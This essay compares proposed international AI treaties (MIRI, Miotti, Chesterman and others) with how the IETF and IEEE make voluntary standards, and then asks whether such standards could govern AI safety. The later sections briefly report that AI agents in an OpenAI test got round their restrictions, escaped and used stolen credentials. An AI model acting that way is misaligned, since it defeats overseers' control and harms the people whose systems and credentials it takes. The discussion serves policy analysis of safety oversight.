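The draft has a larger gap in how it handles existing models, and the gap becomes more serious as stronger models are released before a treaty. The draft mostly leaves the use of existing models alone because, as of August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would have to control the use of models that could, which would mean more intrusive monitoring.

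Leaving the treaty would be harder than joining it. A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, a condition taken from older arms treaties. During the notice period, it would have to ship out or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. For the United States, that would mean dismantling much of what its largest technology companies own. An administration that had decided to leave seems very unlikely to comply.

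MIRI's *Summary* describes how governments could reach the full agreement in steps. They would start with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then add secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come after the two countries had tested verification together.

### The veto comes back

Baruch wanted violators to have no veto, but MIRI's draft treaty would give one to the United States and China, the two states most able to violate it. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, would need the council's consensus, so the United States could block an inspection in Nevada and China could block one in Inner Mongolia. Either state could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty.

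The draft makes up for this outside the council. Both countries would run their own verification, using their intelligence services and everything the technical body collects. A party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could also take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence, as the 1946 terms did. The council would review any such action, but because it works by consensus, a member that had acted could presumably block a finding against itself.

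So the vetoes would protect each superpower from the institution but not from the other. Peace between them would depend on mutual deterrence, with the technical body supplying facts that both sides could check. This arrangement may be the most they would accept, but it would be much weaker than a world authority that punishes violators. Its legal basis is also doubtful, because many states reject the idea that self-defence covers a threat that is not yet imminent.

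### Fifteen seats and no veto

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related proposal, keeps most of the same prohibitions but has a very different council. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its International Superintelligence Agency would have a technical secretariat, a conference in which every party has one vote, and an Executive Council of fifteen members. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the Security Council, and the conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms.

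This council would have the same membership structure as the Security Council, but no veto. A simple majority could approve a challenge inspection. If all 15 members were present, that would take eight votes, one fewer than the Security Council needs for a decision. The ten elected members could therefore order an inspection in China or the United States even if all five permanent members opposed it. Appointing or dismissing the director-general would require a two-thirds majority.

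If Anyone Builds It justifies the five reserved seats on the grounds that the same states were the original nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which would probably have failed without them as central partners. But the NPT survived for more than twenty years without China and France, which did not join until 1992. An AI treaty could probably manage without France or Russia at first, but not without China, whose developers are among the closest to the frontier.

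### Designs that rely on other institutions

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted a shorter treaty two years before MIRI's. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) also set the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, and required safeguards above 10²¹. It was stricter than MIRI's in that it banned possessing and using systems above the ceiling, as well as developing them. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took more than ten times the permitted computation, so states would have had to take it out of service.

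The treaty would not create a governing body. Each state would enforce the rules at home, and all of them would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. The treaty states no voting rule for these meetings. The states would also promise to negotiate over an agency that could check compliance, adjust the thresholds and eventually lift the ban. Until then, a state that suspected someone of building highly dangerous AI would report it to the Security Council, which a treaty cannot oblige to act.

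*International AI Institutions* describes Nindler's proposal for an International Enforcement Agency that would write safety protocols and support a treaty on AI research. In extreme cases, the agency could call on force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Security Council's permanent members could then veto the agency's most serious decisions.

Chesterman models his proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency on the IAEA. He suggests that, as at the IAEA, a Board of Governors should oversee daily operations and the full membership should meet once a year. The agency's main prohibition would cover lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and systems that pose a real risk of escaping control. It would also draw up safety standards, trace those responsible for "rogue" AI and warn governments of emergencies. Enforcement would become gradually stricter.

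In a blog post, OpenAI's co-founders called for an "IAEA for superintelligence" that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They did not specify who would hold these powers, how voting would work or what would happen to a government that refused to comply.

| Design | Who sits at the top | How it decides | What it can forbid | Who carries out decisions |
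|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch | A UN authority; seats left to negotiation | Majority, with no veto over punishment | Dangerous nuclear work by anyone else | The authority, with states imposing penalties |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China at first | Consensus | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, some AI research, large undeclared chip clusters | States, coordinated by a technical body |
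| If Anyone Builds It | Five permanent and ten elected members | Majority; two-thirds to appoint or dismiss the director-general | Superintelligence, and unsupervised work towards it | States, supervised by a technical secretariat |
| Miotti | All parties, at a yearly conference | No stated rule | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and human-level AI | Each state at home |

None of these designs copies the whole Security Council. The fifteen-seat draft takes its reserved seats from the Council, its three-part structure from the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its voting rules from the IAEA. MIRI's two-member council has vetoes like the Security Council's, and the commentary cites Chapter VII as a precedent for protective action. But the commentary names the IAEA's board as the model for the council. Miotti and Nindler would use the existing Security Council. Chesterman and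 OpenAI took the IAEA as their model.

### One body inspects, another punishes

In the nuclear system, different institutions do these two jobs. IAEA inspectors report to the agency's Board of Governors, whose 35 members have no veto. If the board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it reports the case to the Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure for serious cases, and Scher and colleagues would let their proposed council's recommendations go to the UN in the same way.

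The advantage is that great powers cannot veto the finding of fact. In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Council, which ordered sanctions that December. In June 2011 the board reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor, although Russia and China voted against the move. The Council took no action on Syria, but the finding still stood.

An AI agency's inspectors might discover that a data centre had trained a model above the legal threshold. The agency's board would decide by majority vote that the host state had broken the rules, and would refer the case to the Security Council. The Council could then declare a threat to the peace and order other states to stop selling chips to the host state.

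Delay would be a much bigger problem than in the nuclear case. More than ten months passed between the board's vote on Iran and the first sanctions. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours and complete a run a thousand times larger in about four months. Referral could punish a violation but would rarely interrupt one, so requiring inspectors to approve a run before it starts matters more than anything the Council could do later.

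The likely violators also differ from those in the nuclear case. The NPT allows the five permanent members to keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA's full inspections apply to states that have promised not to have any, so the states with vetoes are seldom the ones accused of violations. With AI, inspectors would most need to watch the United States and China. A referral against either would end in a veto, although other governments could still respond to the published finding on their own.

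This arrangement would work best against a third country that the United States and China both wanted to stop. That would be useful, because a ban that covered only the two leading countries would not last long. But the arrangement could not make either of them keep its own promises.

### Choosing votes, seats and powers

A veto need not apply to everything. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI based its challenge inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. The United States and China are parties to that convention, so both have already accepted, at least on paper, that neither can block an inspection alone. The precedent has a serious weakness, because no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Still, it suggests that MIRI conceded more veto power than it had to.

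Weighted voting is another possibility. At the International Monetary Fund, votes roughly follow financial contributions. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, enough to block the biggest decisions alone because they need 85%. An AI body that weighted votes by computing power would probably give the United States far more votes than China, which would then have little reason to join. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a more promising rule. Its parties can tighten limits on chemicals already covered by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the new limits bind every party. An AI treaty could require majorities both of states with large data centres and of states without them, so that neither group could impose changes on the other and no single state could block a change.

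A small council could act quickly and would reflect who leads in AI, but the two leading countries do not control everything the treaty depends on. According to Scher and colleagues, a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and a Dutch one, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print them. The Netherlands might reasonably want a seat in exchange for restricting its most valuable company. Taiwan is harder to include because China claims it as its territory. MIRI suggests copying the agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

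A body must also have some powers it can use without waiting for a vote. In both MIRI drafts, the director-general can change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This time limit protects members from an overzealous official, but it also means deadlock favours whoever wants looser rules, because a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models every year. The drafts could reverse this by lowering the threshold automatically each year unless the council voted to stop it.

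### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

Many critics reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology behind these designs. *International AI Institutions* quotes Kaushik and Korda, who liken indiscriminate regulation of AI to regulating "the concept of nuclear fission itself". Stewart argues that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material. He prefers a milder IAEA service as a model, in which outside experts assess whether a country's regulators are ready for a nuclear programme. Drexel and Depp think that even if inspections could work technically, states would find such intense oversight too difficult to negotiate.

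Kaushik and Korda's point is an argument against a ban on AI in general, but not against a limit on the largest training runs. Stewart's point is partly right, because anyone who has a finished model can copy it like any other file. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody can recall released models, and aim only to prevent large modifications to them. But the chips needed to train frontier models are physical objects made in a handful of factories, and in that respect they resemble enriched uranium. The nuclear analogy is therefore fairly good for controlling the training of new frontier models, but poor for controlling existing ones.

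The IAEA's history supports Drexel and Depp's doubts about negotiation. The agency opened in 1957, became central to non-proliferation only with the NPT of 1968, and gained its stronger inspection powers in 1997. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would give states 120 days to locate and register their large chip clusters. The staged path partly answers these doubts, but it works only if AI develops slowly enough for the stages to be completed.

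### Power, abuse and exclusion

A body strong enough to stop superintelligence could itself be dangerous. Howard, another critic covered in *International AI Institutions*, warns that central control over frontier AI would benefit the companies that already lead and criminals willing to steal their models. MIRI's draft would also give governments new reasons to watch people, since it provides for interviewing AI researchers and checking where they work. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, but many more people work in neighbouring fields.

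Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. They also suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and multilateral controls. Their case is less convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, because that person would be accepting surveillance and research bans now to guard against a distant danger.

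The strongest states could also abuse the rules, for example by claiming that a rival's data centre was close to producing superintelligence as a pretext for an attack. MIRI's draft forbids using protective action to seize territory or change a regime, and requires the attacker to publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone, but it has no independent judge. Gutierrez's plan, which appears in the same literature review, would let states and AI developers challenge official warnings before an arbitration board. MIRI's agreement could include a similar board, though the United States and China would have to accept its rulings.

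Other countries that joined could buy chips, use existing AI and be safer from a race they cannot stop by themselves, while those that stayed out would lose access to the chips. That gives even reluctant governments a strong reason to join, but it also pressures them. India and Pakistan objected to fifteen governments making law for everyone in Resolution 1540, and they would have a stronger case against a council of two. The fifteen-seat draft is much less open to that objection, but under it the United States and China would have to accept inspections they could not block.

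## How do the IETF and the IEEE make standards that spread without legal force?

Anyone can join the IETF's mailing lists and object to a proposal. The IETF has no members, so it has no seats or vetoes. The IEEE has members and counts their votes. Both rely on the need for compatibility to get their standards adopted, and that need ranges from very strong to almost absent, depending on the standard.

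### TLS 1.3, from sketch to standard

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. The IETF worked on version 1.3 for nearly five years. *New Handshake Flows for TLS 1.3* (Rescorla, 2013) sketched new ways for a browser and a server to open a connection. Rescorla, who worked at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, posted it as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit and that has no official standing.

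An idea like this normally needs a working group to become a standard. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Bradner, 1998) explains that each group needs a charter with specific tasks and deadlines, and enough outside interest that it does not look like one company's project. A TLS group already existed, and in April 2014 it published the first version of its own draft, edited by Rescorla. It revised the draft 28 times over the next four years.

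When a chair thinks a draft is ready, the group gets a "last call", a final chance to object. TLS 1.3 needed three, according to the draft's public log, the IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2018). The first came in November 2016, and the group waited at least two months afterward so that cryptographers could look for weaknesses. The second began in July 2017, but within three weeks a chair, Sean Turner, paused it because trials on the live internet showed more failed connections. Firewalls and similar equipment were dropping traffic that did not look like older versions of TLS. The engineers could not order anyone to replace that equipment, so they made the new protocol look more like the old one. The third last call came in January 2018.

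Turner then reported to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), whose members are the IETF's chair and the directors of its subject areas. He could point to more than ten separate programs that already used the draft to communicate with one another, and to security analyses that used at least three automated theorem provers. The IESG's *UPDATED Last Call* (2018) gave the rest of the IETF until 2 March to comment.

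A single member of the steering group can hold up a standard by voting "discuss". This resembles a veto, but the member has to name a specific problem, and the rest of the group can override the vote. Alexey Melnikov voted "discuss" on 7 March because the text set requirements for programmers working on the previous version, who were unlikely to read it. He switched to "yes" the same day, trusting the editor to deal with the problem. Rescorla, who had joined the steering group by then, recused himself. The group approved the standard on 21 March, and it came out in August as RFC 8446. RFC stands for "Request for Comments", the series in which the IETF publishes its standards and many other documents.

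TechnologyChecker's *HTTP Protocol Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reported that by the third quarter of 2026, TLS 1.3 carried 72.7% of secure web requests, and another 21.2% used QUIC, a newer protocol with TLS 1.3 built into it. TLS 1.3 became this widespread even though nobody had to adopt it. The data come from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, and they include bots, so they measure requests on one very large network, not the number of people using these protocols.

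### Rough consensus

People take part in the IETF as individuals, even if an employer or a government pays for their time. The IETF has no membership list, so it can't determine who would be entitled to vote. Instead, a working group's chair decides whether the group has reached rough consensus. Under Bradner's rules, 51% support is too little and 99% is more than enough, but there is no exact threshold.

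In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) argued that no percentage of support can settle whether a group has consensus. A good chair asks who cannot live with a proposal, and why. The group must then either change the proposal or explain why the objection does not justify a change. If the chair judges that the group has properly considered and answered the objection, the work can go ahead even if the objector is still unhappy. The objector can appeal, and a technical error is always a valid ground for doing so.

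Resnick tests this with two extreme cases. In one, a hundred people support a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In the other, an engineer who has lost an argument recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues and including some from sales, to write in on his side. If the chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply, the chair can rule in favour of the five or so experts who answered the original objection.

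At IETF meetings, chairs sometimes gauge opinion by asking people to hum for or against a proposal. The hum helps the chair decide where to start the discussion, and because hums are hard to count, it doesn't seem like a vote. Final decisions belong on the mailing list, where people who could not travel can still object.

An IETF group can answer an objection without giving way to it, as happened with 0-RTT, the most controversial part of TLS 1.3. This feature saves time by letting a returning browser send data in its first message. But an attacker could record that message and send it again, which does no harm if it requests a news page but might if it makes a payment. A former area director was worried about this. The group kept the feature, added a warning, and barred other protocols from using it until somebody had written down how they could do so safely.

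Resnick also rejects deals in which two engineers each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal, because the finished standard then has both faults. Diplomats routinely make such deals, and the Security Council would probably pass few resolutions without them. Engineers can usually avoid them because they have a shared test of who is right, which the IETF calls "running code". Two teams can independently write programs from the same draft and see whether the programs connect. If they don't, the draft is probably wrong or unclear, regardless of what the engineers' employers prefer.

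The weakness of this process is how much it depends on the chair. Resnick wrote his document partly because he thought chairs were starting to decide by counting heads. In *Making Decisions in the IETF*, Nottingham and Resnick (2026) proposed that chairs record whether they upheld or discounted each persistent objection, and why. That would make appeals easier to judge, but the proposal was only a draft as of July 2026.

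### The IEEE counts votes

An IEEE standard begins with a project authorisation request, which sets out what the standard will cover and why it is needed. If the IEEE's standards board approves the request, a working group writes a draft. The draft goes to a separate ballot group, whose members each declare an interest category, such as producer or user. No category may make up more than a third of the group.

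A draft passes an IEEE ballot only if at least 75% of the group return a ballot, fewer than 30% of those abstain, and at least 75% of the yes and no votes are yes. In a group of 200 where 160 respond and ten abstain, the draft needs 113 of the remaining 150 votes. The working group must also try to resolve the comments that come with "no" votes. It sends the changes and any unresolved objections back to the voters, who can change their votes. Finally, the standards board checks that everyone followed the procedure.

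The IEEE authorised work in March 2014 on the technology now sold as Wi-Fi 6. The first full draft won only about 58% in a working group vote that required 75%, and the board did not approve the finished standard until February 2021. Numerical thresholds can also produce a stalemate. An IEEE group working on very fast short-range radio split between two rival designs, neither of which could reach 75%, and gave up in January 2006 after about three years.

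The IEEE writes the Wi-Fi standards, but a separate industry association, the Wi-Fi Alliance, tests whether products follow them and lets those that pass carry its logo. The Alliance began certifying Wi-Fi 6 products in September 2019, seventeen months before the IEEE formally approved the standard. Companies wanted to sell compatible equipment as soon as the design was stable and had no reason to wait for formal approval.

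### Why companies adopt a standard

A network is worth more to each user as others join, which economists call a network effect. A company gains from adopting a standard if

a + bn > c

where *c* is the cost of switching, *a* is the benefit the company gets even if nobody else switches, *n* is the number of others who have adopted the standard, and *b* is the value of being able to connect to each of them. Once a standard is established, *n* is so large that adopting it is worthwhile even if *a* is zero. A company that abandons the standard loses the whole of *bn*. A browser maker could invent a better kind of encryption tomorrow, but its browser could not use it with any website until the website's owner installed it too.

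The same formula explains why new standards often struggle, because *n* starts close to zero. TLS 1.3 had two advantages. Browsers and servers automatically use the newest version they both support, so adopting TLS 1.3 early did not cut anyone off, and *c* was low once the engineers had fixed the firewall problem. A few companies also control most browsers and a large share of web traffic, so a handful of software updates could increase *n* enormously.

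How widely a standard is adopted depends heavily on who has to act. The share of requests reaching Cloudflare that use encryption designed to resist future quantum computers rose from 32% to 57% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributed an earlier stage of this growth to browser updates, which most users never notice. The figure was only about 12% for the servers of the websites behind Cloudflare, which many different operators have to update, though it doesn't measure quite the same thing.

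### IPv6, thirty years on

The internet's older addressing system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for all the devices that need one. The IETF published a replacement, IPv6, in December 1995, with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses. In the third quarter of 2026, IPv6 carried 29.5% of web requests on Cloudflare's network, down from 31.3% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). Bots made up a growing share of the traffic, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean people are abandoning IPv6. Among Google's users, the share using IPv6 was higher, approaching half in 2025. Both figures are low for a standard that is more than thirty years old and solves a problem everyone agrees on.

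A device with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address, so a company that adopts IPv6 has to keep IPv4 running and pay for both. It gets very little in return, because almost everything on IPv6 is also available on IPv4. In the formula, *c* is high while *a* and *b* are close to zero, so even a large *n* doesn't help much.

When an established company switches to IPv6, most of the benefit goes to others. If every established company switched, a new internet provider could do without scarce IPv4 addresses, which it otherwise has to buy or rent. But established companies already have IPv4 addresses, and they can use equipment that lets many devices share one. This makes some services harder to run, but the company avoids the cost of switching.

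IPv6 has spread further in India, where adopters do benefit from it. Heise online reported that in 2025 more than two-thirds of requests from India to sites offering both IPv4 and IPv6 used IPv6, compared with less than one-third worldwide. Reliance Jio, a mobile operator launched in 2016, built its network around IPv6 from the start because it had far too few IPv4 addresses for the hundreds of millions of customers it soon gained.

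TLS 1.3 and IPv6 went through much the same IETF procedure, so the procedure cannot explain why TLS 1.3 succeeded and IPv6 stalled. A voluntary standard spreads quickly when the company that pays for the change also gains from it. If the gains go mainly to others, adoption may still be incomplete after thirty years, even when the need for the standard is widely accepted.

### Wiretaps and other political demands

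In 1999, while working on internet telephony, IETF engineers had to decide whether to build in features for wiretapping. Many countries require telephone companies to let police with legal authority listen to calls. After a long public argument, the IETF announced in RFC 2804, published in May 2000, that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards.

The IETF gave two main reasons for not designing wiretapping features into its standards. Wiretapping laws differ from country to country, so an international body was the wrong place to design features around them. And a system with a built-in way to listen is more complicated, and therefore harder to secure. The IETF said it took no position on whether wiretapping was right or wrong. It also encouraged anyone who designed such features to publish them so that others could find flaws, and the network equipment maker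 Cisco published its own design as an RFC in 2004.

Later events have supported the security argument. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies, and their targets included the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. But an engineering body that declines a political demand cannot prevent states from pursuing it elsewhere. Despite the IETF's refusal, governments got their wiretaps by putting the requirement into national law, and other standards bodies, including the European institute ETSI, wrote the specifications.

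The IETF took a firmer line in 2014, a year after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. It declared that pervasive monitoring was an attack and that engineers should design protocols to resist it where possible. Nottingham and Resnick use this as an example of a decision that binds every working group and that no group can set aside by its own consensus.

Banks ran into this attitude over TLS 1.3. Older versions had a mode that let anyone with a server's private key decrypt recorded traffic, and banks used it to look for fraud and intruders on their own networks. TLS 1.3 removed that mode. Banking representatives complained in September 2016, more than two years after the group had started its draft, and the group did not restore the mode. The SSL Store's *The IETF has FINALLY published TLS 1.3 as RFC 8446* (2018) said the approval ignored "last-minute" concerns, which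 is a bit unfair to the banks, since they had raised them eighteen months earlier. Turner's final report mentioned no threatened appeals or extreme discontent. Later in 2018, ETSI published a variant of the protocol that gave the banks the decryption they wanted.

States can also block traffic that uses a standard. In 2020 China's national firewall began blocking connections that used an experimental addition to TLS 1.3 for hiding the name of the website a user was visiting. Compatibility gives companies a strong reason to adopt a standard, but a government that controls the network may prefer to lose the connections.

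### Who takes part, and who pays

Anyone can read the IETF's standards for free and join its discussions by email, but following those discussions closely takes a lot of time. TLS 1.3 ran to about 150 pages and took years of work, and employers pay most of the people who can keep up with that work to do it. Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson, Juniper and Google have long been among the companies whose staff write the most RFCs. The Internet Society, a non-profit that gets most of its income from the .org domain, covers much of the IETF's budget. Meeting fees and corporate sponsors provide most of the rest. The IEEE charges membership fees and sells many of its standards.

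Critics say that large companies therefore dominate both bodies. TLS 1.3 offers some support for this view. Its editor, who came from Mozilla, recused himself from the steering group's decision, but Adam Roach, another Mozilla engineer, voted for it. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (2026), part of the current rewrite of the IETF's rules for working groups, lists the affiliations of Salz, Schinazi and Bradner as Akamai, Google and Harvard (retired). None of this is improper, but people from poorer countries, small companies and consumer groups are much less likely to take part.

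Defenders of the IETF reply that a large company gains little by sending more people, because chairs are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count supporters. The IETF also limits how many voting members of the committee that chooses its steering group can come from one employer. Rivals watch each other closely, and they would have no reason to adopt a standard that helped only one company. Without them, the standard would be worth little even to the company that wrote it. Nottingham and Resnick also acknowledge that the IETF does not claim to represent anyone. They think its legitimacy comes from its expertise and the success of its standards.

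The IEEE is more vulnerable than the IETF to packed meetings because it counts votes. In June 2006 its standards board suspended a working group on mobile broadband after complaints that the chipmaker Qualcomm and its allies had too much influence, partly through consultants who had not made clear whom they worked for. The group later resumed with one vote per company instead of one per person. This remedy was effective, but it came only after well-funded rivals had complained.

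The IETF's defence works well against a company that tries to flood a discussion, but much less well against one whose support the standard needs to succeed. Nottingham and Resnick would let chairs give weight to whether companies intend to build a proposal. This is sensible, since a standard that nobody builds is useless, but it gives a dominant browser maker influence that no chair can take away. In 2012 the IETF published DANE, a standard that would have let website owners vouch for their own encryption keys through the domain name system. The major browsers never adopted it, so it had almost no effect on the web.

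## Can that process produce safety standards for AI?

Engineers can write safety standards for AI by rough consensus or by ballot, and some already have. Getting developers to follow them is much harder, because a company that ignores a safety standard can still sell its product. An AI model works just as well if its developer skips a safety test, and it may reach customers sooner.

### The case for standards bodies

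Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) made the first full case for governing AI through existing standards bodies. It mainly covered the IEEE and a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards organisations. Cihon expected standards to spread safer practices and build trust between rivals. A laboratory that publicly committed to a standard would tell outsiders something about its methods without revealing its research. He also valued the influence that standards bodies give experts, who help write rules that companies may follow worldwide, whereas scientists on a UN expert group can only advise governments.

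Cihon's best evidence came from standards for how companies manage themselves. In 2017, organisations in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, even though certifying one site could cost over $100,000. Companies paid because a certificate improved their reputation with regulators and customers. Voluntary standards can therefore get companies to spend money on problems that mostly affect other people. But Cihon acknowledged that ISO 14001 had not solved the larger environmental problems. The standard requires companies to manage their pollution but does not limit how much they emit.

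### Mueller and Yoo's second-best argument

Mueller and Yoo (2025) went further in *Taking Standards Seriously*, arguing that voluntary standards, written by private bodies through open discussion, are the best attainable way to govern AI. An ideal system would be democratic, expert, fast and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict, so no real institution has all of them. AI will need detailed specifications whoever writes them, so Mueller and Yoo asked which real institution would write them best, mostly comparing standards bodies with government regulators.

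Government regulation has several disadvantages compared with voluntary standards. Companies can abandon a bad standard, but they must all follow a bad technical rule until the regulator changes it. Governments also struggle to hire experts, since some new AI PhDs can earn up to $800,000 in industry. Lawmaking is slow, too. EU officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act around systems built for a single purpose, then had to rework it when ChatGPT became popular. A law also normally applies only within one country, while companies anywhere can adopt a standard.

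Mueller and Yoo concede that companies have little immediate reason to adopt a standard that costs money and brings no tangible benefit. They rely on lawsuits, public anger and, above all, the threat of regulation to provide the incentive. A company might accept a demanding voluntary standard to avoid a worse compulsory one.

That threat has to be credible, and their own argument gives reasons to doubt that it is. The second Trump administration's hostility to regulatory agencies, which they cite in favour of a system that needs few officials, also makes companies less likely to fear new regulation. The threat also varies by country, since an American regulator has little power over a Chinese developer that doesn't sell in the United States.

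Lawsuits may work better for moderate harms. A court could treat a company's adherence to a standard as evidence that it took reasonable care, which would give companies a reason to adopt one. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the prospect of being sued does much less to prevent a catastrophe.

Their claim about global reach is weaker for AI than for the internet, as they partly admit. Two computers need the same protocol to communicate, but a developer can follow one country's safety rules without affecting how its systems work elsewhere.

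They argue more convincingly that engineers are better than legislators at writing technical specifications. That supports letting engineers write the rules, but it doesn't show that following them should be optional. The EU's AI Act already leaves much of its technical detail to European standards bodies.

### When it pays to ignore a standard

In 2019, Cihon identified the main difficulty by distinguishing "network standards", which companies follow because each gains from doing what the others do, from "enforced standards", which require a company to give something up for the benefit of others. With a network standard, companies only have to agree on which one to use. An enforced standard can create a prisoner's dilemma, in which all companies would be better off if they all complied, but each does better by not complying, whatever the others do.

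An internet standard is adopted when *a + bn > c*, but for a safety standard *b* is close to zero, because a developer's own testing does not become more valuable to it when its rivals also test. The developer therefore adopts the standard only if its private benefit *a* exceeds the cost *c*. The formula leaves out the harm that the standard prevents to other people.

Suppose a developer would have to spend $20 million a year to isolate its attack tests properly. Doing so would save the developer $5 million in expected lawsuits and lost business, and save other companies $100 million in expected damage. The precaution would have a net benefit of $85 million overall, but would leave the developer $15 million worse off.

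The threat of regulation is unlikely to close that gap. If new rules would cost a developer $50 million, and its own good behaviour makes them two percentage points less likely, behaving well saves it only $1 million on average. Most of the benefit of avoiding regulation goes to its competitors, including any that cut corners. The incentive is stronger for a developer so prominent that a single accident could lead to a new law.

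*Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024) found that technical AI standards, such as those for exchanging data, encouraged investment, while frameworks on privacy and effects on society discouraged it. Companies may see the technical standards as a help and the other frameworks as a burden, but investment figures don't show whether anyone followed either.

The incentive is weakest where there are no customers. Cihon thought a safety standard for basic research would be especially hard to establish, and knew of no precedent for one. The Hugging Face breach began in this setting, where no customer could have asked for a certificate before the test.

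### Measuring safety

Safety has no test as simple as the IETF's running code, because a model that behaves well today may still do something dangerous tomorrow.

A model that passes every test may still misbehave in use. If it misbehaves in none of *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be close to one in a thousand, which would mean close to a thousand failures a day for a model that handles a million tasks daily. This bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use. The agents in OpenAI's test got round their restrictions in ways the company had not planned for, and trials limited to expected situations would not have revealed them.

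Tests for dangerous capabilities have the opposite problem. If a model fails to design a pathogen, it may be unable to, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools. A standard could specify the instructions and tools so that every laboratory ran the same test, but someone outside the laboratories could later find a better way to draw out the capability.

In a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules*, one speaker said the central difficulty in benchmarking is estimating uncertainty under stated assumptions. Another said that standards for a company's procedures can stay fairly general, but technical benchmarks must change as models improve. Mueller and Yoo cite the lack of simple measurements as a reason regulators should not set performance targets, but it is just as much of a problem for a private body that tries to set them.

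They also warn against writing standards too early. In the 1980s ISO designed network protocols in advance, with the backing of many governments, but they lost to simpler ones that internet engineers had already built and tried. A premature safety standard could also give a false sense of security. But learning from experience works poorly for rare catastrophes, because the first such experience may be the catastrophe. A reasonable compromise is to standardise early what engineers already understand, such as cutting a computer off from the internet, and leave uncertain measurements open to frequent revision.

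*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that people broadly agree frontier AI needs standards, but often leave unclear what kind they mean. A standard could be a shared vocabulary, a test, a management procedure or a limit on risk, and agreement on the first three does not settle what the limit should be.

### Which AI rules would enforce themselves?

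| Rule | What a developer loses by ignoring it | Does it enforce itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Message formats for agents | The ability to connect its agents to other companies' systems | Yes |
| Agent identification | Access to services that require it | Only if enough services require it |
| Crawler preferences | Little, unless websites block its crawler | The format does, but obedience does not |
| Containment of attack tests | Nothing that customers would notice | No |
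| Dangerous-capability tests | Perhaps some cautious customers | No |
| Training limits | Nothing, and it may gain a stronger model | No |

Message formats can spread quickly. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI, one of its closest rivals, announced support four months later. Each new tool that used the protocol made it more useful to every developer, and nobody had to wait for a standards body to approve the protocol.

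Agent identification could spread in a similar way if banks and large websites refused agents that could not prove who they belonged to. It would help investigators trace accidents and constrain companies that want other people's systems to accept their agents. It would do less against agents that have already escaped and stolen credentials, as OpenAI's did, because an agent using stolen credentials can look like their rightful owner.

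Crawlers are programs that collect web pages, often to train AI models. Websites need a common format for stating their preferences about this use so that crawlers can read them. But a crawler can read "do not use this for training" and still download the page for training. A website can block the crawler if it recognises it, but that protection comes from the block rather than the format.

The last three rules in the table matter most for catastrophic risks, and none enforces itself.

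Companies that control a service others need can sometimes pressure them to follow a standard. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require shops that accept their cards to follow a common security standard, and shops that refuse can face higher fees or lose the ability to take cards. Cloud providers could likewise refuse to rent large numbers of chips to developers without safety certification. But a provider that refused would lose a very large customer to a less demanding rival, and some leading developers have their own data centres.

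### What exists in 2026

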